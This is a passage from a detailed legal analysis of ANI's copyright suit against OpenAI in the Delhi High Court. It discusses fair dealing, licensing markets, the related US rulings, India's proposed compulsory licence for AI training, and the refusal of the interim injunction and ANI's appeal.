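*Kadrey v. Meta* was a similar suit over the Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative, since people read a novel for entertainment but use a language model for tasks such as editing emails or translating text. But he took seriously the theory of market dilution, under which a model harms authors if it floods the market with machine-written works that compete with theirs, even if none of those works copies a sentence. Akshat Agrawal (2025), in *Obiter > Ratio*, identifies market dilution as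 one of the two main points on which the judges differed.

Meta won because the authors had not developed the evidence. In a summary of American rulings, Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, writes that training is usually not fair use in Judge Chhabria's view, but that Meta prevailed because of poor lawyering on the other side. Both the authors and ANI faced a judge who wanted proof of market harm, and both had little to offer.

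In his fairness analysis, Justice Bansal quoted Judge Alsup's rejection of the argument about harm from competing works, but from *Kadrey* he quoted only the passage about purpose. The Digital News Publishers Association had told him that the judge in *Kadrey* had recognised a possible effect on the market for news and other factual writing. He did not respond to that point in the analysis, so a reader of the ruling could easily think that the two American judges agreed about harm.

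The market dilution argument would probably help ANI less than it helps novelists. A model can write a thousand romances unaided but needs a source to report a new event, so ANI would keep its advantage in being first. The risk to ANI comes afterwards, when software can turn one agency's report into dozens of rewritten versions within minutes and potential subscribers may decide that a rewritten version is good enough. To rely on the dilution argument, ANI would have to persuade an Indian court that competition from non-infringing text can make the training unfair, which is contested even in the United States. OpenAI argues in its New York dispute with book authors that the law does not recognise dilution as harm at all.

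### Whether a lost licence fee is harm

ANI told the court that OpenAI had signed licences with the Financial Times, the Associated Press and Condé Nast, and by doing so had acknowledged their copyright. It said OpenAI's arrangements with similar agencies covered both training and generating answers, and that OpenAI had chosen not to pay ANI.

A company may buy a licence to avoid a lawsuit, or to get something other than copyright permission, such as access to a subscriber-only archive, so buying one does not amount to an admission that it was needed. ANI's argument is stronger as a claim of economic harm. The licensing deals suggest that news organisations can sell training rights. ANI had offered OpenAI a licence before suing, and it loses that sale if OpenAI may use the articles for free.

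The standard objection is that this reasoning is circular, because it assumes the copyright owner was entitled to a fee, which is what the court has to decide. If a critic quotes a paragraph of a novel without paying, the novelist loses whatever fee the critic might have paid. If that loss counted as harm, no quotation could ever be fair. According to Mondaq, the court in *Kadrey* refused for this reason to count a lost market for training licences. The court in *Bartz* took the same position, according to the copyright blog Copyhype, whose author thinks both courts were wrong.

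American courts have not always accepted the objection. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a federal appeals court in New York counted lost licence fees against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, because publishers already had a workable system for selling permission to photocopy. A lost fee is easier to treat as harm when buyers already pay such fees.

Sag (2026) makes the opposing case in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, written for the New York litigation against OpenAI. He argues that owners cannot control the market for transformative uses, that licences bought for access or to avoid litigation do not establish a wider market, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. The point about access is a good answer to ANI. Its website is free and open to crawlers unless they are blocked, so OpenAI had less to buy from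 ANI than from a newspaper with a paywall. The point about scale is a weaker answer, because ANI is a single large agency that could sign one contract covering its whole archive.

Justice Bansal did not answer the argument about licences when he assessed fairness. He recorded it among ANI's submissions, but when he discussed competition and damage he did not mention the three licensees or the possibility that ANI had lost a fee. He came closest when explaining why he would not grant an injunction, writing that needing licences from multiple sources would make developing a model economically unviable. That concerns developers' costs and leaves open whether ANI has suffered a loss.

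The cost argument is stronger for small companies than for OpenAI. In a filing of 1 September 2026 in the New York litigation, the US government (2026) warned that a ruling against fair use would hamper competition, because only the largest technology companies might have the capital to pay for licences. An Indian start-up could make the same argument with some force. OpenAI's existing licences show that it can afford at least some.

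The Division Bench could fill this gap on appeal. It could adopt the circularity objection and hold that lost training fees never count. If it instead treated an established licensing market as relevant, ANI would need to know what OpenAI's contracts cover. The Associated Press deal would be the most informative, since the Associated Press is also a news wire. A fee paid purely for permission to train would help ANI a great deal, and much more than a fee for a live feed or the right to display articles. OpenAI holds those contracts, so ANI has another reason to pursue discovery.

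### The American position after *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first American appeal ruling on AI training and fair use came two months after the Delhi judgment and went against the AI developer, Ross Intelligence. Ross, a legal research start-up that has since closed, had trained a search tool on headnotes from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, Bibas (2025) rejected the fair use defence, revising his own 2023 opinion. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that he found that Ross's use threatened both Westlaw's business and Thomson Reuters' opportunities to license data. The Indian Music Industry cited his decision in Delhi, but Justice Bansal did not discuss it in his fairness analysis.

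On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling. The panel held that headnotes can be copyrighted. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises that conclusion as a misuse of the merger doctrine. The holding could be relevant to ANI because headnotes, like news reports, are short factual texts with limited room for originality.

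The cases differ, however, in the product at issue. Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw, and Ross's lawyers conceded at the June hearing that the two services were, at some level, the same to a user, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. The Third Circuit treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing research platform (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*). The court also stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, but lawyers expect litigants to test how far its reasoning extends almost immediately (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

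Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, presents the decision as holding that training is not fair use whenever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. That rule would directly support ANI's argument about OpenAI's licences. But Law360's narrower description fits better with the court's own effort to leave generative AI out of its decision, so ANI would be unwise to rely heavily on the broad reading.

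No American appeals court has yet decided whether training a generative model is fair use. *Bartz* settled. In *Kadrey*, according to Contreras, there was no immediate appeal on fair use, and as of July 2026 a trial was due on other issues. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw a consensus forming in February that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but sharp disagreement on much else.

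The next important decision should come from New York, where news publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works are suing OpenAI. The US government supports OpenAI in that case, and Rijo reports that several of the outside briefs argue against the market dilution theory. A ruling there would not bind an Indian court, but it would concern ChatGPT and news, unlike *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Both sides have also submitted expert evidence of a kind the Delhi court has not yet had.

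## The government's proposal for a compulsory licence

While Justice Bansal was hearing the case, a government committee was working on a proposal to let developers train on copyrighted works without permission but require them to pay. The DPIIT, which handles copyright policy, set up the committee in April 2025. The committee published its plan for public comment that December in DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025).

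The committee's work overlapped with the lawsuit. Its members included Adarsh Ramanujan, one of the two amici, and Ameet Datta, a lawyer for the Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry in the Delhi case. The committee consulted OpenAI and received a submission from ANI. The members thought it unwise to wait for the courts to finish.

### How the licence would work

Parliament would add a mandatory blanket licence to the Copyright Act. This is a single permission that covers every copyrighted work, and owners could not refuse it. The scheme would work as follows:

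1. A developer obtains works lawfully and trains on them without asking anyone. It may not break through a paywall, but once it has paid for access, it needs no further permission to train.
2. It files a form stating what classes of work it used, where they came from and whether they were, for example, news or fiction. It does not have to list individual works.
3. Once it earns money from the trained system, it pays a fixed percentage of its gross global revenue from that system each year, excluding taxes. It owes nothing before then.
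4. A committee appointed by the government sets the percentage and reviews it every three years. Its members would include officials, outside experts, a representative of copyright owners and a representative of AI developers. The rate could be challenged in court.
5. The payment goes to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, which divides it among organisations that each represent one class of work, such as text or music.
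6. Those organisations pay the owners who have registered their works, whether or not the owners are members.

The committee did not propose a rate. One precedent it cites is an Indian case in which FM radio stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue.

Developers would also owe royalties on models they have already trained if those models earn revenue, so OpenAI would have to pay for ChatGPT. The committee reasoned that new companies would otherwise be at a disadvantage. But the requirement of lawful access would apply only to future training. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, at an Indian law school, objects in *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* that this could excuse developers who trained on pirated works, as long as they paid the royalty.

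The scheme would solve one of ANI's main problems in court, which was that it could not identify any article OpenAI had used for training. ANI would only have to register its articles to collect royalties. If an owner sued over unpaid royalties and the developer claimed to have trained only on its own material, the developer would have to prove it.

The licence would cover training, so ANI could still sue over answers that copy its wording. It is less clear whether the licence would cover retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Fetching an article to answer a question is not training, but DPIIT's example of a system "fine-tuned or augmented" with news could be read to include it.

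### What ANI might receive

The figures in this example are hypothetical, except for the 60/30/10 split described below. At a rate of 1%, a developer that earns $10 billion a year worldwide from a chatbot would pay $100 million. If text made up 60% of its training material, the organisation for literary works would receive $60 million. Suppose owners have registered 20 million works with that organisation, including 500,000 ANI reports.

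The organisation could divide the money equally among the registered works, or pay more for valuable ones. In the committee's illustration of the second method, each work gets a score based on website traffic, past licensing, citations, awards and social media engagement. The most valuable works share 60% of the money, the middle group 30% and the rest 10%. If those groups contained 2 million, 3 million and 15 million works, a work in the top group would receive, on average, three times as much as one in the middle group and 45 times as much as one in the bottom group.

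| Method | Payment per work | ANI's total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | $3.00 | $1.5 million |
| By value, with all ANI reports in the top group | $18.00 | $9 million |
| By value, with all ANI reports in the middle group | $6.00 | $3 million |
| By value, with all ANI reports in the bottom group | $0.40 | $200,000 |

ANI's income from the same developer could vary by a factor of 45, depending on the rule for dividing royalties, which each organisation would adopt by majority vote. The novelists and textbook publishers in ANI's organisation would have good reason to oppose an equal division, since a 200-word wire report would earn as much as a novel. Scoring might suit ANI anyway, because licensing is its main business and past licensing counts for 30% of the score in the committee's illustration.

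The total also depends on how many other owners register. If the number of registered works rose to 200 million, an equal division would give ANI $150,000. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation expects payments to be too small to encourage anyone to create new work. That is probably true for a freelance journalist with 50 articles, who would receive $150 in the $3 example. An agency with a large archive could receive much more, especially once several developers were paying.

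ANI might have to wait for its royalties. India's four registered copyright societies cover sound recordings, films, music and scripts, but not news. Another non-profit organisation could represent literary works if it met the government's conditions. Until one did, the collective would hold the royalties for those works, and after three years it would move the money to a welfare fund for creators.

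### The options the committee rejected

Most of the technology companies the committee consulted wanted a free exception for text and data mining. Representatives of the content industry wanted voluntary licences. The committee rejected both, along with several compromises:

| Option | The committee's main objections |
|---|---|
| Licences negotiated with each owner | There may be a billion owners online; refusals would leave gaps in the data; the cost would favour companies that already hold data |
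| A free exception for text and data mining | Owners would receive nothing, even if AI products competed with their work |
| The same exception, with a right to opt out | Small creators may not know how to opt out, and owners cannot check whether developers comply |
| Licences negotiated by owners' organisations | The organisations could demand excessive fees, and many sectors have none |
| A traditional statutory licence, as in broadcasting | Setting rates takes years, and users must find and pay each owner |

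An opt-out signal on ANI's own website would not protect the same report on a subscriber's site. The case against negotiated licences is weaker for news agencies, because there are few of them and each controls a large archive. OpenAI has already signed licences with some news organisations. But the committee wanted one rule for every kind of work, including works whose owners nobody can find.

The committee also decided against amending the fair dealing clause, because a developer would still have to show in each case that its use was fair, leaving the law uncertain. That prediction has been accurate so far, since OpenAI won on fair dealing in July but still faces an appeal and a trial. However, the committee called the clause an exception with "narrow purposes", whereas Justice Bansal later treated it as a user's right and read it broadly.

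### Nasscom's dissent and the other responses

Nasscom, India's main technology trade body, had representatives on the committee and dissented in August 2025. It wanted to allow text and data mining for training, including commercial training, wherever the developer had lawful access. Owners of freely available pages could opt out with a machine-readable signal, and owners of restricted material could opt out by contract. Developers would have some protection if they did not know that a source was infringing.

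Under Nasscom's plan, ANI could withhold its website from AI training and negotiate a price, which the majority's scheme would not allow. But its subscribers would need to opt out too, and ANI would have no right to payment for anything not opted out.

Other technology companies opposed compulsory payment. In July 2025, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, had asked for an explicit exception. It argued that direct or statutory licensing might be impractical, and that models trained on smaller collections could reproduce those collections' biases.

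Copyright owners objected for the opposite reason. The Indian Music Industry had asked the committee for the right to refuse as well as to be paid, and the News Broadcasters & Digital Association wanted developers to use only works whose owners had opted in. The scheme would pay owners, but they could no longer refuse and so would lose most of their bargaining power. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, responded that compulsory licences "severely devalue copyrighted works" and that the committee had overlooked a promising market for voluntary ones.

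The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology supported the scheme but wanted to exempt developers whose revenue fell below a set minimum. Most committee members thought the exemption unnecessary, because a company with little revenue would owe little. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation points out that revenue is not profit. A start-up that spends far more on computing than it earns would still have to pay, so the exemption seems sensible.

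Obhan, in *India AI copyright paper*, asks why giving private companies access to training data should be a matter of major public interest. According to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique from the SpicyIP blog, the commerce ministry took a different view in February 2024, when it said that developers needed permission for commercial uses outside section 52. Arul George Scaria, the other amicus, titled his 2026 article on the plan *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* The question is fair, because a flat share of revenue that does not depend on which works a developer used looks more like a tax than a price.

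### Whether the court's objection applies to a single licence

Justice Bansal did not mention the committee's plan in his fairness analysis or his reasons for refusing an injunction. In refusing the injunction, he did cite a paper on the social benefits of AI by NITI Aayog, a government policy body. The only objection to licensing in his ruling was that needing "licenses from multiple sources" would make a model economically unviable. The Broadband India Forum had similarly warned that developers would need separate licences from each news agency, newspaper and magazine.

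Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* contrasts the judge's reasoning with the committee's proposal. The judge and the committee agree, though, about the cost of many licences, and the committee rejected individual negotiation for much the same reason. Its scheme would require one form and one annual payment, and no owner could hold back data. The judge's objection about the cost of negotiating therefore does not apply to a single blanket licence.

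The price could still be a problem. A royalty of 1% of revenue would rarely decide whether a model was worth building, but 20% might. Basing the royalty on global revenue makes this more serious, because if India and 19 other countries each took 1% of a developer's worldwide revenue, the developer would owe 20% in total. Charging only on revenue earned in India would avoid the problem, though it would raise less for Indian owners.

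The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation also warns that developers could avoid the royalty by training abroad. The warning predates Justice Bansal's finding that the Copyright Act can apply to such training. If OpenAI persuades the Division Bench to reverse that finding, the concern will apply again, and Parliament will have to state clearly that the royalty covers models trained abroad.

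The finding on fair dealing is a bigger difficulty for the proposal, because developers do not need a licence if existing law already permits training. Thyagarajan notes that the committee had not settled whether it does. The Centre's researchers had anticipated this problem and argued that Parliament would have to either limit the royalty to training that is not fair dealing or impose it despite section 52. If Parliament took the first approach and the July ruling stands, OpenAI would owe ANI nothing for training.

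Parliament could choose the second approach, but it would have to justify the payments as support for the people whose work developers rely on, rather than as a way to avoid infringement. Charging developers for past training would be especially hard to defend if that training was lawful at the time.

The ruling also gives developers less reason to accept the scheme. Before July, the scheme offered them legal certainty in return for a royalty, but a court has now provisionally allowed them to train for free. If ANI wins its appeal, a licence that no copyright owner can refuse could become more attractive to OpenAI.

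Some publishers argue that developers still need permission. *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, warns developers not to misread an interim order. The newspaper has an interest in the question, since its digital arm applied to intervene in the case. But the warning is reasonable, because the judge's findings are provisional and concern articles that ANI published openly.

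### The delayed second paper

The committee planned a second paper on whether copyright protects AI-generated works, who their author is, and who is liable when they infringe. In December 2025 it said the paper would follow in two months, and the government was expected to propose an amendment to the Copyright Act afterwards.

Hindustan Times reported on 4 October 2026 that the second paper had still not been prepared (*Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months*). No draft bill appears to have followed, so the royalty scheme remains a recommendation with no legal force. For now, ANI can obtain payment for the use of its content in training only by winning in court or persuading a developer to buy a licence.

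## Why the injunction was refused, and the appeal

Justice Bansal's findings on copyright were enough to defeat ANI's application, because an applicant without a prima facie case cannot get an interim injunction. He also found against ANI on the other two requirements, irreparable injury and the balance of convenience. This makes the appeal harder to win, because even if the Division Bench disagrees with him about fair dealing, ANI must also show that he was wrong to think an injunction would do more harm than good.

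### The licence offer and irreparable injury

The judge concluded at paragraph 265 that ANI's claim was quantifiable and that money could compensate it, because ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for 7.5 million US dollars in October 2024. The Delhi High Court said ANI itself had filed the offer letter with its plaint.

Adarsh Ramanujan had supported ANI on several legal issues, but not on this one. He told the judge that ANI wanted OpenAI to take a licence, and that this showed money would satisfy it. The Broadband India Forum added that ANI was already claiming damages.

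This reasoning is conventional, and it suits a company whose main business is selling licences. ANI's complaint about lost advertising does not change the result, since that loss is also financial. The $7.5 million is only a rough guide to ANI's loss, because the offer covered video and photographs as well as news text, and only OpenAI's records could show how many articles it used. But a loss that is hard to calculate is not necessarily irreparable, and courts often estimate damages from incomplete records.

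The objection is that an owner who sells licences also has the right to refuse them. If offering a licence always showed that money would be adequate compensation, a developer could ignore the offer, use the work and pay only if it lost a lawsuit years later. News agencies, which license everything they produce, would hardly ever get an interim injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the United States Supreme Court held that a willingness to license does not by itself rule out irreparable harm.

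Justice Bansal relied partly on the fact that ANI's plaint did not allege any loss of subscribers or syndication income, so he did not lay down an automatic rule. An agency that could show it was losing subscribers, or suffering harm to its reputation that is hard to value in money, would have a better argument than ANI had.

### What ANI's orders would have required

The judge thought an injunction would significantly affect OpenAI's functioning in a way that money might not compensate for. He was also concerned about the millions of people in India who use ChatGPT, many of them for free. Ramanujan had warned him that a "blanket injunction" would harm those users.

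ANI did not ask him to shut ChatGPT down. According to the Delhi High Court's order of 19 November 2024, it wanted OpenAI to stop "in any manner using" its works and to disable ChatGPT's access to them. The cost of obeying would depend on how a court worded the order:

| Possible order | What OpenAI would have to do | Likely effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ANI's own website out of training and search | Maintain its existing block | No change |
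| Stop using ANI's reports on subscribers' websites | Find those reports across the Indian press, or block the sites | Fewer sources for Indian news |
| Delete stored ANI articles | Search its datasets and remove them | Little or none |
| Stop operating models trained on ANI's articles | Withdraw the models or train new ones | Severe |

Only the last of these would deprive people of ChatGPT. ANI's phrase "in any manner using" can be read to include it, so the judge had some reason to worry. But a court can grant less than an applicant requests, and the judge did not consider a narrower order when he discussed the balance of convenience.

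There are also good reasons to refuse some of the narrower orders. OpenAI argued that deleting the articles before trial would give ANI the final relief it seeks. Deletion could also destroy the best evidence of which articles OpenAI used, and ANI needs that evidence. An order covering subscribers' websites would affect newspapers and broadcasters that may want ChatGPT to find their pages.

An order to keep ANI's website blocked is harder to object to. OpenAI was already blocking the site voluntarily, so the order would have put almost no burden on the company, and it would have protected ANI if OpenAI changed its mind. The judge could also have told OpenAI to keep accounts or deposit money with the court, as Indian judges sometimes do in patent disputes. He saw no need for any of this because, in his view of the law, OpenAI was not infringing. These options would become important if the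 Bench found that OpenAI probably was infringing.

According to Srivastava, ANI argues on appeal that the finding of harm to AI development "sits uneasily" with OpenAI's own statement that ANI's content is a minuscule fraction of its training data. ANI reasons that if the fraction is so small, a model can do without it.

That is persuasive for future models but less so for existing ones, since removing the influence of even a few articles from a trained model may be difficult. OpenAI can also reply that other publishers would quickly ask for the same order. The Broadband India Forum warned of "cascading effects", and the Digital News Publishers Association's members include The Times Group, India Today Group and The Hindu. But each later applicant would have to prove its own case, and a judge could weigh the combined burden then.

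### Blocking crawlers as an alternative to an injunction

The judge also counted against ANI its failure to block crawlers from its own website. ANI accepted that it could block them, and he saw no sign that it had. ANI objected that OpenAI could still copy ANI's reports from subscribers' sites. The judge answered that subscribers could block OpenAI too, and might have commercial reasons for not doing so.

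ANI's failure to block its site is relevant to urgency, because a company asking a court to stop an activity should normally take simple steps to stop it itself. That failure made little practical difference after October 2024, when OpenAI began blocking the site.

The point about subscribers is weaker. ANI owns the copyright in its reports wherever they appear, and a newspaper that admits crawlers does not give them ANI's permission to copy. When ANI renews subscribers' contracts, it could require them to block AI crawlers, but a newspaper would then have to block its other pages as well or set separate rules for agency copy. Blocking crawlers also would not affect articles that a developer has already copied.

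### The public interest and Indian models

Justice Bansal treated the public interest as an additional factor, citing three earlier patent disputes about medicines. *AstraZeneca v. Intas* (2020) concerned a diabetes drug, *Roche v. Natco* (2025) a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, and *Zydus v. E.R. Squibb* (2026) a cancer drug. An injunction in such a case can keep a cheaper medicine from patients.

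Those decisions support considering the public interest, but their facts differ greatly from ANI's. A patient who cannot afford the patented drug may have no substitute, whereas under the narrower orders someone who asks ChatGPT about the news would still get an answer, only without material from ANI. The comparison is closer if the order would force OpenAI to withdraw its models, so the main issue is again how the order is worded.

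The judge also thought an injunction would harm language models being developed in India, a concern Arul George Scaria had raised about requiring licences. He began his judgment by noting that Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, launched its first such model in February 2026.

An injunction against OpenAI would not bind Sarvam, and might even help it slightly by restricting a much larger competitor. The harm would come from the court's reasoning, because Indian developers and their investors would expect publishers to bring similar suits against them. That concern matters to how a court interprets the Copyright Act, but it is a weaker reason to refuse an order against one American company over one agency's articles, particularly when a judge can limit the order to the facts of the case.

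### What the ruling binds

The ruling leaves ANI without interim protection, but does not bind the judge who tries the suit. *Delhi High Court Holds AI Training to Be Prima Facie Fair Dealing*, a summary by the Indian law firm Fox Mandal, notes that the findings do not settle the issues on appeal either.

In *State of Assam v. Barak Upatyaka* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an interim order that does not finally decide an issue is not a precedent, and that its reasons are only tentative. So if another publisher sued another developer in the Delhi High Court, a different judge could read section 52 differently. After a final ruling, a judge who disagreed with it on a point of law should normally refer the point to a larger bench. High Courts in other states would not have to follow a single Delhi judge's ruling, interim or final.

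Interim rulings are nevertheless influential in Indian intellectual property law, because many suits never get any further. In *Bajaj Auto v. TVS Motor* (2009), the Supreme Court complained that the parties to patent, trade mark and copyright cases mainly fight over the temporary injunction while the suits stay pending for years. The interim decision is then often the only reasoned one, so lawyers cite it. The three medicine cases Justice Bansal cited were all about interim injunctions.

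His own ruling is likely to be persuasive for the same reason. It is long and addresses the main arguments on both sides, and he had help from two amici and six intervenors. It is unclear whether any later Indian decision has cited it. Even if none has, the ruling affects negotiations, because a developer has less reason to pay for a licence when the publisher is unlikely to get a quick injunction.

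### ANI's appeal and OpenAI's challenge

ANI had appealed by 7 September 2026, about six weeks after the ruling. Jha's *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief* gave the hearing date as 8 September, before Justices V. Kameswar Rao and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora. Business Standard's *Delhi HC to hear ANI's copyright appeal against OpenAI on September 14* (2026) then gave the new date of 14 September. On 15 September, Justices Arora and Avneesh Jhingan issued notice, formally calling on OpenAI to respond. Notice does not indicate that the judges think the appeal will succeed, and the refusal of the injunction stayed in force.

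Apart from its objection to the finding of harm to AI development, ANI's reported grounds concern training:

- Indian law has fair dealing, not fair use, and "private or personal use, including research" does not cover commercial copying on this scale.
- News that is free to read is not free to copy and store.
- OpenAI buys licences from publishers such as the Financial Times, and a court assessing fairness should take that market into account.

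In its ground of appeal about free news, ANI seems to misunderstand the ruling, because Justice Bansal agreed that storing even a free article needs the protection of section 52. ANI could more usefully argue that he gave too much weight to its open website.

Srivastava reports a sharper version of ANI's argument about the licences, that if the use is fair dealing, it is hard to see what OpenAI is paying for. OpenAI may have had other reasons to pay, but the judge did not consider them, so the Bench would be the first to do so.

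OpenAI had won in July, so it had no order to appeal against. Indian civil procedure lets the respondent to an appeal contest findings that went against it, and this is probably how OpenAI is challenging the judge's view that the Copyright Act can apply to training abroad. Deccan Chronicle reports that OpenAI filed the challenge on 21 November. The court had listed the appeal for hearing on 5 December 2026.

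### How far the Division Bench can interfere

The leading authority on appeals of this kind is *Wander v. Antox* (1990), a dispute over the trade mark of a calcium tablet. Antox had made the tablets for Wander under an agreement. After the two fell out and Wander turned to another manufacturer, Antox sued and asked for an interim injunction. A single judge in Madras refused it, but a Division Bench re-examined the material and granted it.

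The Supreme Court restored the refusal. It held that an appeal court should not replace a judge's discretion with its own just because it would have decided differently. The appeal court may interfere if the judge acted arbitrarily, capriciously or perversely, or ignored settled principles on interim injunctions. If the judge could reasonably have reached that conclusion on the material, the appeal should fail.

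*Wander* is an awkward precedent for ANI, which is also asking a Division Bench to reverse a single judge's refusal. But the restraint it requires applies to judgments about evidence and convenience, not to the meaning of a statute, over which a judge has no discretion. If Justice Bansal misread section 52, he applied the wrong law to ANI's prima facie case, and the Bench can correct him without finding that he was unreasonable.

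ANI's best ground is therefore its argument about private use and research. The relevant facts are hardly disputed, since OpenAI admits at least temporary storage and sells access to its models. The Bench can read the Act and the precedents to decide whether the private use and research clause covers such a company. OpenAI's territorial argument is also largely a question of law, so the Bench can review it just as freely.

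The law determines whether a court must consider a market for training licences, and whether it may ignore how much of a work the defendant copied. How heavily those factors weigh against OpenAI depends on facts, such as what its licences cover. The Bench could rule that the judge should have considered both factors and still find ANI's evidence insufficient.

ANI will find it hardest to overturn the finding on the balance of convenience. The judge had the licence offer before him, OpenAI's block was already in place, and both amici had warned him about the consequences of ruling for ANI. That material could reasonably support a refusal. ANI's best route is to argue that he weighed the harm a sweeping order would cause without considering whether a narrower order would protect ANI. That would be an error of approach, not just a disagreement about the balance. Challenging his comparison of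 ChatGPT's answers with ANI's articles would also be difficult, because he examined the texts and gave reasons.

The Bench could therefore agree with ANI about the Copyright Act and still refuse the injunction. OpenAI could then carry on as before, but ANI might welcome the result because it would remove OpenAI's main defence to the training claim, at least provisionally, and strengthen ANI's position in negotiating a licence.

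The Bench could also dismiss the appeal on *Wander* alone, since the findings on convenience are enough to support the refusal, and leave the meaning of section 52 for trial. Justice Bansal's reading would then remain the most detailed Indian ruling on AI training without a higher court having examined it. The Bench has good reason to avoid this outcome, because the legal questions have already taken up more than a year of argument and other publishers and developers need an answer. Whatever it decides, the losing side can ask the Supreme Court for permission to appeal.

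### What remains for trial

An appeal against an interim order does not by itself stop the suit. Justice Bansal dismissed only the injunction application, and the first page of the judgment also lists ANI's separate application for discovery. That application may matter more to ANI than the appeal, because OpenAI's records could show which ANI reports it collected, where it got them, and whether it still has them.

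Witness testimony will also have to replace much of what the judge took from documents and lawyers' submissions. OpenAI's engineers could face questions about how much text its models retain, and ANI's executives about subscribers and advertising. ANI can also present the seven examples of ChatGPT's answers that it did not address in oral argument. ANI would probably need changes to its plaint or to the list of issues before it could get rulings on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as such and on the invented interview with Rahul Gandhi.

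If ANI wins, the trial judge will have to choose a remedy. A permanent injunction would raise the same question of scope, but with better evidence about the burden each possible order would impose. On damages, ANI's letter of October 2024 could help it. OpenAI relied on the letter's $7.5 million offer to show that money would be enough, so it would find it hard to argue that ANI's loss is impossible to value. It could still argue that the figure was only an asking price and covered far more than the articles used in training.
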